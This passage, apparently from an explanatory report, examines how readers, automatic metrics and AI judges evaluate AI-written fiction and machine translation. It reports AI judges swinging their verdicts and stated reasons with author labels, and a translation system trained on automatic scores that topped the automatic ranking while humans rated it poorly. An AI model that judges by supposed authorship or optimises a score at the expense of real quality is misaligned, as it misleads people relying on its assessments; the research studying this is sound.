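The odds ratio is therefore the square of the odds that the AI text wins. The square arises because the researchers' data have two rows for every choice, one for each text. To get back to a win rate, take the square root first:

w = √OR / (1 + √OR)

For trained readers judging the quality of fine-tuned text, the odds ratio is 1.87. Its square root, 1.37, gives the odds, and 1.37/2.37 is 58%, which matches the paper's own figure. Treating 1.87 as the odds would give 1.87/2.87, or 65%. The same mistake would turn the general readers' 5.42 into 84% instead of 70%.

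The paper's own wording can encourage this misreading. Its supplement describes the odds ratio of 8.16 for style as an 8-fold preference for AI, but trained readers chose the AI text only about 2.9 times as often as the human text. An earlier version seems to contain the mistake itself. It says general readers chose the AI text 61% of the time, but the odds ratio it gives, 1.55, corresponds to about 55%.

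On the Elo scale used in chess, a 58% win rate corresponds to a slight lead of about 55 points, and a 70% win rate to a clear lead of about 150. A player with either lead would still lose often.

### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning seems to have removed mannerisms that trained readers disliked. These readers complained of clichés, overwrought metaphors and narrators who stated what readers could already infer. Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

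With prompting, trained readers were much less likely to choose a text that Pangram rated as AI-written. But nearly all the human texts scored close to 0 and nearly all the AI texts close to 1, so this result mostly restates that trained readers preferred the human texts, and it is limited evidence about why.

The researchers also looked for specific features that might explain the link. To measure clichés, they had a language model list candidates in each excerpt, kept those that two of the researchers independently accepted, and calculated what share of the excerpt's words belonged to clichés. Clichés did put trained readers off, but they accounted for only about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and those readers' choices.

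### How firm the preferences are

Trained readers preferred fine-tuned text, but the evidence is weaker for quality than for style. They favoured it for quality in 58% of 270 judgements, and the paper gives a confidence interval of 52% to 64%. That interval accounts for each reader judging many pairs, but not for three readers judging each pair. Trained readers agreed so often (a kappa of 0.67) that their 270 votes contain about as much information as 270/(1 + 2 × 0.67), or 115, independent votes. This rough correction widens the interval to between 49% and 67%, which includes an even split. For style, the corrected interval is 67% to 82%, still well above 50%.

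General readers' preference for fine-tuned text appears across most authors, not just in a few excerpts. The paper's results for each author combine both groups of readers, but general readers cast seven-eighths of the votes. On quality, the AI's share of votes ranged from 49% for Kazuo Ishiguro and Min Jin Lee to 93% for Cheryl Strayed, and it exceeded half for 28 of the 30 authors. Treating each author as a single observation gives an average of 68%, with an interval of about 64% to 73%.

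The figures for individual authors are much weaker evidence because each depends on a single AI excerpt. Strayed's 93% may reflect one good passage rather than a style that is especially easy to imitate. Likewise, the worst result for style, 18% for Tony Tulathimutte, may reflect one poor passage. Tulathimutte had published only two books for the model to learn from, but across all 30 authors the researchers found no link between the amount of training text and the AI's success.

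### Noise or taste?

General readers agreed with one another far less than trained readers did. On quality, the trained readers' kappa was 0.41 for prompted text and 0.67 for fine-tuned text, while the general readers' values were between 0.08 and 0.12. A low kappa does not rule out a reliable overall preference. In this experiment, it shows how much the AI's share of the votes varies from pair to pair:

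κ ≈ (variance of the AI's share across pairs) / (w × (1 − w))

For trained readers judging fine-tuned text, w is 0.58 and κ is 0.67, so the share preferring the AI text has a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points across pairs. With that much variation, most shares must be near 0% or 100%. All three trained readers agreed on about three-quarters of the pairs, so the AI text clearly won some and clearly lost others. The 58% describes how often the AI wrote the text that trained readers recognised as better.

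On average, 70% of general readers chose the AI text (w = 0.70), with a standard deviation across pairs of only 13 to 16 points. On a typical pair, then, about 55% to 85% of them chose it. A majority preferred the AI text on most pairs, but on nearly every pair a large minority preferred the human text.

That minority could reflect either taste or random choice. If every general reader has a firm preference and 70% prefer the AI's writing, the AI wins 70% of the votes. It also wins 70% if 40% of readers always pick the AI text and the other 60% choose at random, since it gets half of the random votes. A single round of voting cannot distinguish these cases. Showing the same people the same pairs a few weeks later could, because readers who choose at random would often change their answers.

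The readers' explanations suggest that they disagreed at least partly because their tastes differ. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, compared the two groups' explanations. General readers mostly praised text that flowed well and was easy to follow. Trained readers wrote more (126 words on average, compared with 79) and discussed the narrator's voice, the imagery and the characters' inner lives. One general reader complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, an author known for long sentences.

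The 70% figure is a good estimate of how often a randomly chosen reader of this kind would pick the AI's passage over a trained writer's. It is weaker evidence that the AI's passages are better written, because the readers with the most practice at judging prose were much more evenly divided. It is also a poor guide to sales, because a vote counts a mild preference as much as a strong one. A novel that one reader in ten loves and the rest dislike would lose almost every blind vote but could still sell very well.

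### One experiment in two papers

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports the same experiment as the first paper, so their agreement is not an independent replication. Both papers have the same 28 writers, 50 authors, three models and 240 pairs, and their kappas for trained readers are identical.

The two papers' percentages differ partly because Chakrabarty and Dhillon counted each pair once, by majority vote. This tends to enlarge a lead because a two-to-one split counts as much as a unanimous vote. When the AI worked from prompts, trained readers gave the human texts 73% of their individual votes on quality, but the human texts won 83% of the pairs. After fine-tuning, the AI texts won 62% of the pairs with trained readers and 69% with general readers.

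*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* also used only 131 general readers. An early version of *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* used the same number and concluded that fine-tuning had made the two groups' preferences similar, with AI win rates of 58% and 61% on quality. In the later version, which used 516 general readers, the AI win rate among them rose to 70%, and the difference between the groups became statistically significant. The larger sample makes the later conclusion more reliable.

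Chakrabarty and Dhillon's paper adds hour-long interviews with 21 of the 28 writers, held a few weeks after the judging. Several were shaken to learn that they had preferred AI text. One was "pretty horrified", and another said of judging, "you want to always be picking the person". A third suspected they had looked mainly for readability and passed over more unusual writing. Some began to see the value of writing in the process of thinking something through, which a blind comparison of finished texts does not measure.

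Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of texts, and the AI text had won in all of them. In ten, a judge had preferred the AI's text to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred the AI's text to a colleague's. The pairs included both prompted and fine-tuned AI texts, although trained readers had mostly rejected the prompted ones. The writers would probably have been less alarmed by a random sample of the results.

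### The New York Times quiz

A much larger but less controlled test appeared in March 2026, when a New York Times quiz by Kevin Roose and Stuart A. Thompson asked readers which of two short passages read better (FlowingData, 2026). *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* reports that more than 86,000 readers took part and 54% preferred AI text, and cites the quiz as independent support for its own findings.

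With 86,000 people taking the quiz, chance differences between readers hardly affect the result. If each person had voted once, the margin of error would be about a third of a percentage point. The choice of passages matters far more. In the experiment with 30 fine-tuned models, the AI's share of votes on quality varied between authors with a standard deviation of about 13 points. If the quiz had five pairs of passages that varied as much, its average would have a standard error of about 6 points, however many people took it. A result of 54% could then reflect a small preference in either direction. The quiz is good evidence that a large audience does not reliably favour human passages, but weak evidence that it favours AI ones.

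Quiz-takers also knew that they were comparing AI with people. The newsletter writer Max Read argues in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?* that this turns a question about preference into a guessing game. People generally want to prefer human writing, so they choose the passage that seems human. If they wrongly associate smooth, simple prose with people, they will pick the AI's passage for that reason and not because they enjoy it more.

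Read's main evidence is a 2024 experiment by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, in which people correctly distinguished AI poems from human ones 46.6% of the time. Since this is worse than guessing, Read infers that people could hear a difference but attributed each style to the wrong author. That inference is reasonable but limited, because 46.6% is only slightly below chance. It also partly conflicts with Porter and Machery's own explanation. They suggest that readers like AI poems because these are easier to understand, and mistake the difficulty of human poems for incoherence produced by a machine.

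In the experiment with imitated authors, Chakrabarty and Dhillon never told participants whether a person or an AI had written any of the texts. General readers still leaned towards the AI's writing, and they mostly cited its clarity and flow. Some may have suspected that AI was involved, but guessing the author is unlikely to explain the whole preference. Experiments that vary the label can measure how much an author's identity changes readers' verdicts.

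The essay raises two further points about how long such results will stay valid. Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between two responses, so a blind pairwise comparison closely resembles their training. Readers' reactions to style also change. Em dashes were once a mark of polished prose but now arouse suspicion on social media. If readers come to associate smoothness with machines, the same passages could get a different result in a few years.

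### What a 450-word imitation leaves out

The researchers gave writers and models the characters and events of each scene, summarised from a passage by a celebrated author, so neither had to invent a story. Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that imitation is a traditional way of learning to write, and that choosing the words, sentences and point of view is itself creative work. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of prose style, but the experiment does not show whether a model can think of something worth writing about.

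The AI competed against talented writers near the start of their careers who were imitating celebrated authors. The researchers excluded the celebrated authors' own passages because readers might have recognised them or found them online. The AI's 70% win rate over the MFA writers' imitations therefore does not directly measure how readers would compare it with the celebrated authors themselves.

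The writers and the AI also worked under different conditions. The writers had 20 sample excerpts and whatever they already knew of the author. Fine-tuning used, on average, 583 times as much text as the prompts contained, including the rest of the book the test passage came from. GPT-4o then corrected grammar, awkward wording and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned excerpts. These differences don't matter to someone who only wants to know what the technology can produce, but they do matter for the claim that the AI is the better imitator, since a writer who had spent months with an author's complete works might have done better. One of the writers also said they had treated the task partly as paid labour.

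The same people served as writers and judges, so they understood how hard the task was and could explain their choices in detail. But 28 people of similar age and training, all living in the United States, are a narrow sample of expert taste. Some participants thought that MFA programmes push writers towards a common style. Editors, critics or novelists from elsewhere might have disagreed with their judgements.

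All three models date from 2024, and their developers have replaced them with much stronger ones. The early version of the study argued that the results would hold for later models because AI writing had not improved from one version to the next, but the 2024 results cannot confirm that prediction. Trained readers were already not far from evenly split between human writing and what Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote from a prompt alone, so a modest improvement would have closed the gap.

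Length is the hardest limitation to remove. FlowingData says that short, isolated passages do not require sustained coherence, and that longer ones would probably favour human writers for now. A 450-word excerpt can be good without a coherent plot, characters who change or an ending that follows from the beginning. It is also too short to show how often a writer repeats a phrase, which may please a reader once but irritate them by the fortieth time.

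Chakrabarty and Dhillon give two reasons for using short excerpts. They argue that a short passage isolates the voice and quality that a writer has to sustain throughout a longer work, and that language models could not yet write long, coherent narratives without human help, though they expected this to change. The first reason has a limit, because the ability to write one good page is necessary but not sufficient for writing 300. If each 450-word stretch of a novel had a hypothetical 1% chance of containing a contradiction serious enough to spoil the book, a single excerpt would almost always be free of one, but a 100,000-word novel, with about 222 such stretches, would have an 89% chance of containing at least one.

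The researchers also estimate that fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words costs a median of $81, compared with $25,000 for the writers in the study. They note that the $81 excludes the human work of turning the raw text into a publishable book. Readers judged only short excerpts, so their preferences do not show that the generated text would make a novel that readers would want to finish.

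Testing whole novels in the same way would be expensive. At 250 words a minute, a pair of 450-word excerpts takes under four minutes to read, while a pair of 100,000-word novels takes more than 13 hours. The study paid general readers about $15 an hour, so comparing two novels once would cost about $200. General readers made 1,890 quality judgements of fine-tuned excerpts, and the same number for novels would cost about $378,000 in readers' pay alone. This expense makes automatic scoring tempting for long fiction.

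## How does knowing the author change readers' verdicts?

Blind tests hide the author, but readers usually know, or think they know, who wrote a book. Researchers have therefore also shown readers texts labeled as human or AI, sometimes falsely. Readers tend to rate the same text lower when they believe an AI wrote it. The drop is modest, but it can cancel the lead that AI writing has in some blind tests.

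### One story about a bus, in 30 styles

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells the same story about a quarrel on a bus in 99 ways. In *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) took 30 of these versions from Barbara Wright's English translation and gave GPT-4 a plain version of the story with a brief instruction to rewrite it in each style. Each of 556 people saw five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched a named style, such as Cockney or science fiction. Thirteen language models did the same task.

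The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One saw no authors' names, one saw correct labels, and one saw the labels swapped, so that GPT-4's passage carried Queneau's name.

| Labels | People who chose the AI passage | Models that chose the AI passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Correct labels alone would not have revealed a bias. A result of 47.8% could mean that readers found the passages about equally good and ignored the labels, or that they preferred the AI's text but marked it down because of its author. Swapping the labels separates these explanations, because the passages stay the same. Suppose the text gives the AI passage a lead of t percentage points, and a human label is worth l points to whichever passage carries it. Then

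correct labels: 50 + t − l = 47.8

swapped labels: 50 + t + l = 61.5

Subtracting one equation from the other gives 2l = 13.7, which is the bias that Haverals and Martin report. The label therefore shifts choices by about 6.9 points and the text by about 4.7. With these values, people who saw no labels would choose the AI passage 54.7% of the time, close to the actual 55.3%. Because the label had a larger effect than the text, honest labelling was enough to remove the AI's lead.

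For the models, the difference between swapped and correct labels was 34.3 points, two and a half times the difference for human readers. All 13 models had a stronger bias than the human average. When 14 models judged passages written by all 14, the difference was still 25.8 points, so the bias does not depend on GPT-4's writing.

Besides distinguishing human from AI, the labels contrasted a celebrated author, Queneau, with a commercial product, and "written" with "generated". Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and the models' bias stayed about as large. They ran this check only on models, so some of the 13.7-point bias in people may reflect respect for Queneau.

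The models chose GPT-4's Cockney passage 23% of the time when the labels were correct and 90% of the time when they were swapped. The reasons they gave also changed with the labels. One model praised the phonetic spelling in Wright's version when it was correctly labeled, and another called the same passage "nearly incomprehensible" when the label credited it to GPT-4. These results are a reason to hide authorship from AI judges, whatever other faults they may have.

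People's choices were steadier on one passage with a rule they could check. It was meant to be a lipogram, a text that leaves out a chosen letter, but GPT-4's version used the forbidden *e* nine times. Models chose that version 29% of the time when the labels were correct and 64% when the labels were swapped and it was credited to a human. Among people, 12 of 31 chose it with correct labels and 6 of 33 with swapped ones. Groups this small could differ that much by chance, but there is no sign that people excused the mistakes because they thought a human had made them.

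### The study behind the 2026 headlines

In August 2026, news outlets reported that readers preferred AI stories to human ones, citing Sears and Weisberg's *Bot or not* (2026), from Villanova University. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, 1,682 adults in the published version each read one of six short stories. People had written three, and ChatGPT had written the other three on similar themes. The researchers told each participant either that the author was human or that it was an AI, sometimes falsely.

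On average, participants rated the AI stories higher than the human ones for quality and engagement. But they also gave higher ratings to stories they believed a person had written, whoever the real author was. AI stories labeled as human-written received the highest ratings, as one would expect if the text and the label each affected ratings separately.

The evidence that the human label raised ratings is stronger than the evidence that readers preferred the AI's text. The same stories appeared under both labels, so differences between stories cannot explain the label's effect. But the AI's higher ratings come from comparing three AI stories with three human ones, and one unusually dull human story could account for much of the gap.

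Sears and Weisberg also ran two detection experiments with 905 other people, who read one human story and one ChatGPT story and guessed which was which. Participants were right about 40% of the time in one experiment and 52% in the other. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) gave only the lower figure, while the paper's abstract describes performance as no better than chance. Guessing would rarely produce a result as low as 40% unless the experiment had fewer than about 100 participants. Readers in that experiment may well have noticed a difference but attributed it to the wrong author, as Read suggested about AI poems.

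Participants who said they knew a lot about AI did better at this task, while those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. This suggests the two kinds of story differ in ways some readers can learn to recognise.

### Sixteen experiments on disclosure

Raj, Berg and Seamans initially reported, in *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), that disclosing the use of AI had no meaningful effect on evaluations. This was surprising because Messingschlager and Appel (2022) had found that readers became less absorbed in a story when they believed an AI had written it.

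Raj, Berg and Seamans then changed their conclusion in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, which reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants. All of them read text that ChatGPT had written, but the researchers told some of them that it was by a person, usually "a participant in a prior study". According to *Lit bots beware*, from the University of Michigan, where Berg works, believing that AI was involved lowered evaluations by an average of 6.2%. For a text that would otherwise score 5 out of 7, that is about 0.3 of a point. An effect this small is easy to miss in a single experiment, and some of the 16 showed no significant drop on some measures.

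"We threw everything at it," Berg said of the attempts to reduce the penalty. The researchers' *Online Appendix* describes what they tried:

- They varied the text, using poems and prose, first and third person, different emotions, and characters who were humans, animals, aliens or robots. Alien characters reduced the penalty on two of three measures in one experiment, but not in a follow-up.
- They asked some readers to judge artistry and others to judge objective quality and coherence. The penalty was about the same for both groups.
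- They had some readers start with an article about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities, which made no significant difference.
- They gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture. In one experiment this made the penalty larger.
- They described the AI as a tool that a person had used. Readers still rated the work lower than work by a person alone.

Lower ratings may not mean lower sales. In one of these experiments, participants could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample, and the label did not significantly affect how many did so. Abel and Johnson, in *Is this a Bad sign for Human creativity?*, found something similar with a GPT-4 story in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half of more than 650 readers that Brown had written it. After reading half the story, readers were willing to spend as much money and time to finish it under either label, although almost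 40% later said they would have paid less for AI work. Both tests are limited, since 10 cents is very little and people who are halfway through a story may want to know how it ends.

### What judges look for when they don't know

In 2024, the University of California, Santa Barbara held a student story competition that accepted work by people, AI or both together. Entrants explained in a separate file how they had made their stories, and the three judges did not see these files until they had chosen a winner. Park, the head judge, recalls in *Creative Writing and AI* (2026) that the question of authorship soon became less important. The judges looked for voice, style and what Park calls the "pulse of life".

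Of the 41 entries, 16 were by people alone, 4 by AI alone and 21 by people and AI together. All four AI-only stories finished in the middle of the ranking. Park attributes this to AI's strength in what marking schemes reward, such as tidy organisation and realistic dialogue. The judges found no startling new literary form in any category. Most stories, human ones included, followed a familiar pattern with a clear resolution.

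The winner, Rachel Chang, worked with Claude 3 Sonnet on a story narrated by a robot. Chang asked the model what a robot would find interesting about stargazing, built a plot from the answers and wrote a draft in a mixture of Chinese and English. The model translated the draft and expanded some descriptions, and Chang revised the result. The win is weak evidence that collaboration produces better stories, because a random draw would have had a 51% chance of picking a mixed entry. Most entrants were novices, so the middle of this ranking is a modest standard.

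The judges' guesses about authorship were sometimes badly wrong. All three felt certain that one oddly worded story about a fish detective involved a lot of AI, but a student had spent 15 to 30 hours writing it without any. A more natural-sounding story was entirely AI-generated and took less than an hour. Park concludes that telling human from machine work is "virtually impossible", but a few mistakes don't support so strong a claim, especially since people familiar with AI did better in Sears and Weisberg's experiments.

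### Is the label effect a bias?

One view is that a literary work is only its words, so readers who change their verdict when the author label changes are biased, and a blind test shows the work's true quality. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) takes such changes as a sign that people distrust and dislike AI-generated art. The view's most famous support in literary theory is Roland Barthes's essay "The Death of the Author". Dorothea Lasky, the only living poet in Porter and Machery's experiment, also supports it. When told that readers had liked the AI's poems better, she replied, "I don't care who wrote it", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare*.

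The opposing view is that a work's value depends partly on who wrote it and why. A memoir of a parent's death loses something if the author's parents turn out to be alive, even though every sentence is the same. Knowing the author can also help a reader understand the text. Haverals and Martin cite research in which readers understood satire better when they knew what its author intended. Park argues that people write to make sense of their lives and to have others understand them, a purpose that generated text cannot fulfil. On this view, a blind test leaves out part of what readers value.

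The disclosure experiments offer some support both for the view that readers have a legitimate reason to rate AI work lower and for the view that they are biased. Raj and colleagues found that readers considered stories less authentic when told they were by AI, and that this statistically accounted for their lower ratings. If authenticity is a legitimate reason to value a story, these readers made no mistake. But the penalty was just as large when the researchers asked readers to judge objective quality and coherence, and a story's coherence does not depend on who wrote it. That looks like bias, although the final rating was of general appeal, so other feelings could have influenced it.

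An author label cannot make a passage more Cockney, so it is harder to defend readers changing their minds about that than about how moving they find a poem. Still, a reader who is unsure how Cockney a passage is may sensibly trust the writer who devised the exercise. If the labels are false, that reader chooses wrongly because the researchers deceived them, and not necessarily because of prejudice against machines.

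For practical purposes, the choice of test depends on what someone needs to know.

| Practical question | Suitable test |
|---|---|
| Can an AI write text that these readers like as much as a person's? | Blind comparison |
| How will readers receive AI work that a publisher labels honestly? | Comparison with correct labels |
| How much does a judge's verdict depend on the supposed author? | The same texts with true and false labels |
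| Will people pay for AI work? | Purchases with the labels that buyers would really see |

Competition organisers who want to reward the best text should hide who wrote each entry, as UCSB did, but those who want to reward a writer's achievement need to know how the work was made. The correctly labelled comparison is the relevant one for lawmakers considering compulsory AI labels. Its results depend on attitudes to AI, so they may go out of date even if AI writing stays the same. The 16 disclosure experiments ended in June 2024, and the researchers leave open whether the penalty will last as AI writing becomes more common.

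## Can automatic scores or AI judges replace human judges?

Human judges are slow and expensive, especially for long texts, so researchers have long tried to score writing by computer. Automatic scores are good for separating broken machine output from usable output, but much less reliable for comparing the best machines with people. AI judges, language models that grade or rank work in place of a person, share some of these weaknesses. Machine translation provides the longest record, because researchers have scored it automatically since the early 2000s and regularly checked the scores against human judgements.

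### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, compares a machine's translation with a reference, meaning a translation of the same text by a person. It measures how much wording the two share:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

p₁ is the share of the machine's words that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference and equals 1 for all others.

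Suppose the reference is "the committee rejected the proposal late on Monday", and a program produces "the committee accepted the proposal late on Monday". The four shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5. Their product is 0.125, and its fourth root is 0.59, which is a high score for a translation that reverses the meaning.

A second program produces "late on Monday the panel turned down the plan", which could be a good translation of the same sentence. Its shares are 5/9, 2/8, 1/7 and 0/6, so its score is zero. In practice researchers calculate BLEU over a whole test set, so one sentence without a matching four-word sequence cannot reduce the score to zero. But a program that often chooses different words from the reference translator will still score lower.

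BLEU was useful when translation programs produced garbled sentences, because a less garbled sentence usually shared more words with the reference translation. It is less useful for telling competent translations apart. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compared three translation programs on texts about language technology. BLEU and two other automatic scores differed only slightly between the programs, but human annotators found one program much worse than another.

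Newer metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on human ratings. They can recognise a paraphrase, and some versions need no reference at all. For those that use one, a bad reference can still distort the scores. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tested this by putting errors into references, for example by changing the painter Vicente Siso to Pablo Picasso. Even the two most robust metrics scored a translation higher against the reference with the wrong name about a quarter of the time. Errors of this kind reversed the order of up to 8 of 36 pairs of translation systems. Real references have errors too. In the nine sets the paper examined, annotators had marked at least one error in 19% to 87% of the passages.

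### The dispute over human parity

In March 2018, Microsoft announced that its software had reached human parity in translating news from Chinese to English. Its researchers had asked bilingual raters to score sentences one at a time and found no statistically significant difference between the software's translations and those of professionals.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk repeated the comparison later that year with professional translators as raters. The raters had no significant preference for either version's faithfulness to the Chinese when they saw isolated sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. They found the human version more fluent in both cases.

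The likely reason is that some mistakes can't be seen in a single sentence. A program might translate a company's name three different ways in one article, and each sentence would look fine. So the 2018 parity claim depended partly on how much text the judges saw. Although the comparison was blind, the human judges missed a difference that mattered to readers.

### What the latest evaluations found

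The field's main evaluation takes place each year at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems, and human judges evaluated translations for 16 language pairs. For most pairs, annotators read each passage in the context of its document, marked the errors as minor or major, and then gave the passage a score from 0 to 100.

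Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs, and human translators did so for 6 of the 15 pairs that had a human translation. Results varied widely by language. From English into Russian, Gemini scored 83.4 and the human translation 70.5, but from English into Icelandic, Gemini scored 77.6 and the human translation 87.5.

The human translation's position has also moved up and down from year to year.

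| Evaluation | Position of the human translation |
|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | First in 5 of 6 language pairs |
| 2024 | First in none of 3 |
| 2025 | In the top group in 6 of 15 |
| 2026 | Highest average score of 44 systems, although only some pairs had a human translation |

The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from Kim and colleagues and cover the pairs for which annotators marked errors by category. The 2026 result comes from *In the Blind*, by Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), who took part in that year's evaluation and analysed the human scores that WMT released. The languages and annotators changed between years, and in 2025 the organisers began choosing harder source texts, so these results don't establish that machines overtook people in 2024 and then fell behind.

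The 2026 lead needs particular care because annotators scored different systems on different passages, and only 6 of the 16 pairs that Kanojia and colleagues analysed had any human translation. In safer comparisons, on identical passages, people who translated from scratch scored 5.7 points higher than the team's own machine-made entry. The gap was 14.3 points for speech and 3.6 for everything else. Annotators judged translated speech against the original video, which the team's translation models did not receive, so part of the human lead may reflect better information.

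Averaging the scores differently can also change the ranking. Translations that people made by correcting machine output came eighth when Kanojia and colleagues averaged over passages, but second when they averaged over documents. Each spoken document counts as one passage, while a software document can contain up to 37, so speech makes up 20% of the passages but 66% of the documents. Neither average is wrong, but averaging over documents gives speech more weight.

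Human judges are also an imperfect standard. In 2025, the correlation between annotators who scored the same passages was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but 0.23 for Chinese. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found that crowd workers tended to mark down human translations that diverged from the reference and to favour literal machine translations. According to Slator, WMT organiser Tom Kocmi has said that the human translators WMT hires face fatigue and time pressure, and that claims of human parity are unreliable.

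Counting errors may also miss flaws in literary translations. In 2025, literary texts received the highest scores of any kind of text, which surprised the organisers. They suggest two reasons: the literary texts had not gone through the selection for difficulty, and annotators looking for errors may give high marks to a correct translation that has lost the author's voice.

In a small follow-up on Serbian, one researcher marked especially idiomatic passages as well as errors. A system called GemTrans, which had ranked mid-table, had the largest share of idiomatic wording at 5.7%, compared with 4.2% for the human translator and about 3.5% for Gemini, but it also made many grammatical mistakes. A single score combines these qualities, and readers of a novel might weigh them differently from readers of a manual. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) similarly found that machines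 were ahead of the human reference on accuracy but behind it on fluency.

### What happens when developers train on the score

WMT also ranks systems automatically before the human judging. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) warned that this ranking might favour systems that use automatic scores to choose among several candidate translations. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every human-judged language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Human judges rated it as good but clearly behind the leaders. Its developers had used two automatic scores as a training signal, and the organisers think this may explain the difference.

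The worst case was translation from English into Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic scores, but human annotators gave it 3.2 points out of 100, compared with 78.5 for the human translator. Many systems wrote in Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, and Shy-hunyuan-MT probably did too. Automatic scoring can easily miss this mistake if it does not include a check of the target language.

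Kanojia and colleagues saw the same weakness when they used automatic scores to pick the best of up to 26 machine translations of each document. Of the 3,277 translations their first method chose, about 145 were in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. They fixed this with a language check, but the automatic scores still didn't match human ratings. TranslateGemma had the best average MetricX score of any model, but human annotators gave the documents the team took from it an average of 54 points, compared with 81 for those from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

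Three automatic metrics agreed closely with one another across all the candidate translations, good and bad. Most of this agreement came from recognising broken translations. Among the translations that people had rated best in the 2025 evaluation, the correlation with human scores was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. For pairs of translations of the same passage, the best metric's scores matched the human verdict on which was better 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

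This is a serious limitation for comparisons with people. Almost any reasonable score will show when a machine is much worse than a professional, but these metrics are worst at detecting the differences that remain once both produce good work.

### Scoring creativity by the distance between words

Translation has a source text to check against, but a story does not. One way to score creativity without a judge is the Divergent Association Task, in which a person or a model lists ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A computer represents each word as a list of numbers, based on which words tend to appear near it in a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "cat" and "dog", have similar numbers and count as close. The score is the average distance between the first seven valid words, multiplied by 100:

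score = 100 × average of (1 − similarity) over all 21 pairs

Suppose, using invented distances, that "cat" and "dog" are 0.2 apart and each is 0.9 from "invoice". The average distance is 0.67, which gives a score of 67. Replacing "dog" with a word that is 0.9 from both "cat" and "invoice" raises the score to 90.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues (2024) gave the task to several language models and compared their results with those of 100,000 people, in a study later published in *Scientific Reports*. GPT-4 scored above the human average, Gemini Pro scored about the same as it, and other models scored lower, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Artificial intelligence can now beat average humans in creativity, study finds*. The most creative people still outscored every model by a significant margin, according to the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most*. GPT-4 dates from 2023,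 and developers have since released far stronger models, so we can't tell from this study how the most creative people compare with AI now.

University of Toronto Mississauga's *Is that AI platform more creative than you?* points out that scores on the word-distance task correlate with performance on standard creativity tests, including writing. But that correlation comes from people. People who are good at finding unrelated words may also be good at inventing plots, because both draw on the same habits of mind. A language model learns from text which words appear together, and the scoring program uses similar information. The model could therefore do well on the task without being equally good at stories.

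The task also rewards novelty without considering whether an idea is appropriate, as Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) argue in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*. A program that picked nouns from a dictionary at random would probably score well, although few people would call it creative. Nakajima and colleagues found that smaller models often appeared the most creative on a revised test that also takes appropriateness into account, while advanced models gave more appropriate but less novel answers. A ranking of models on this kind of test therefore depends heavily on how researchers define creativity.

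### Four kinds of judge for the same stories

Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas (2024), in *Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, had 60 people and 60 language models write stories of up to five sentences. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", and avoid the obvious plot. After removing unsuitable entries, the researchers scored the remaining 431 stories in four ways.

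| Judge | Whose stories did better | What the verdict followed |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic measures | People's on novelty, surprise and diversity; AI's on complexity | Statistics of the words and sentences |
| Two experts, both psychology graduate students with creative-writing experience | Broadly in line with the automatic measures | Complexity of meaning |
| 96 non-experts | AI's | Complexity of language, such as the number of words |
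| Three AI judges: Claude, Gemini and GPT-4 | AI's | Complexity of language, such as the number of words |

The split between experts and non-experts resembles the one in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's work, where general readers liked prompted AI prose and trained readers did not. The AI judges' judgments were closer to those of the non-experts, so they might be a rough stand-in for ordinary readers of short texts but would be a poor replacement for an expert panel.

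The AI judges also agreed with one another more than the experts or the non-experts did. Their agreement on qualities such as creativity and surprise ranged from 0.86 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.62 to 0.90 for the experts and 0.43 to 0.71 for the non-experts. A researcher who checked only for consistency would have chosen the AI judges. But judges can be consistent because they share a bias, and length seems to have influenced all three AI judges.

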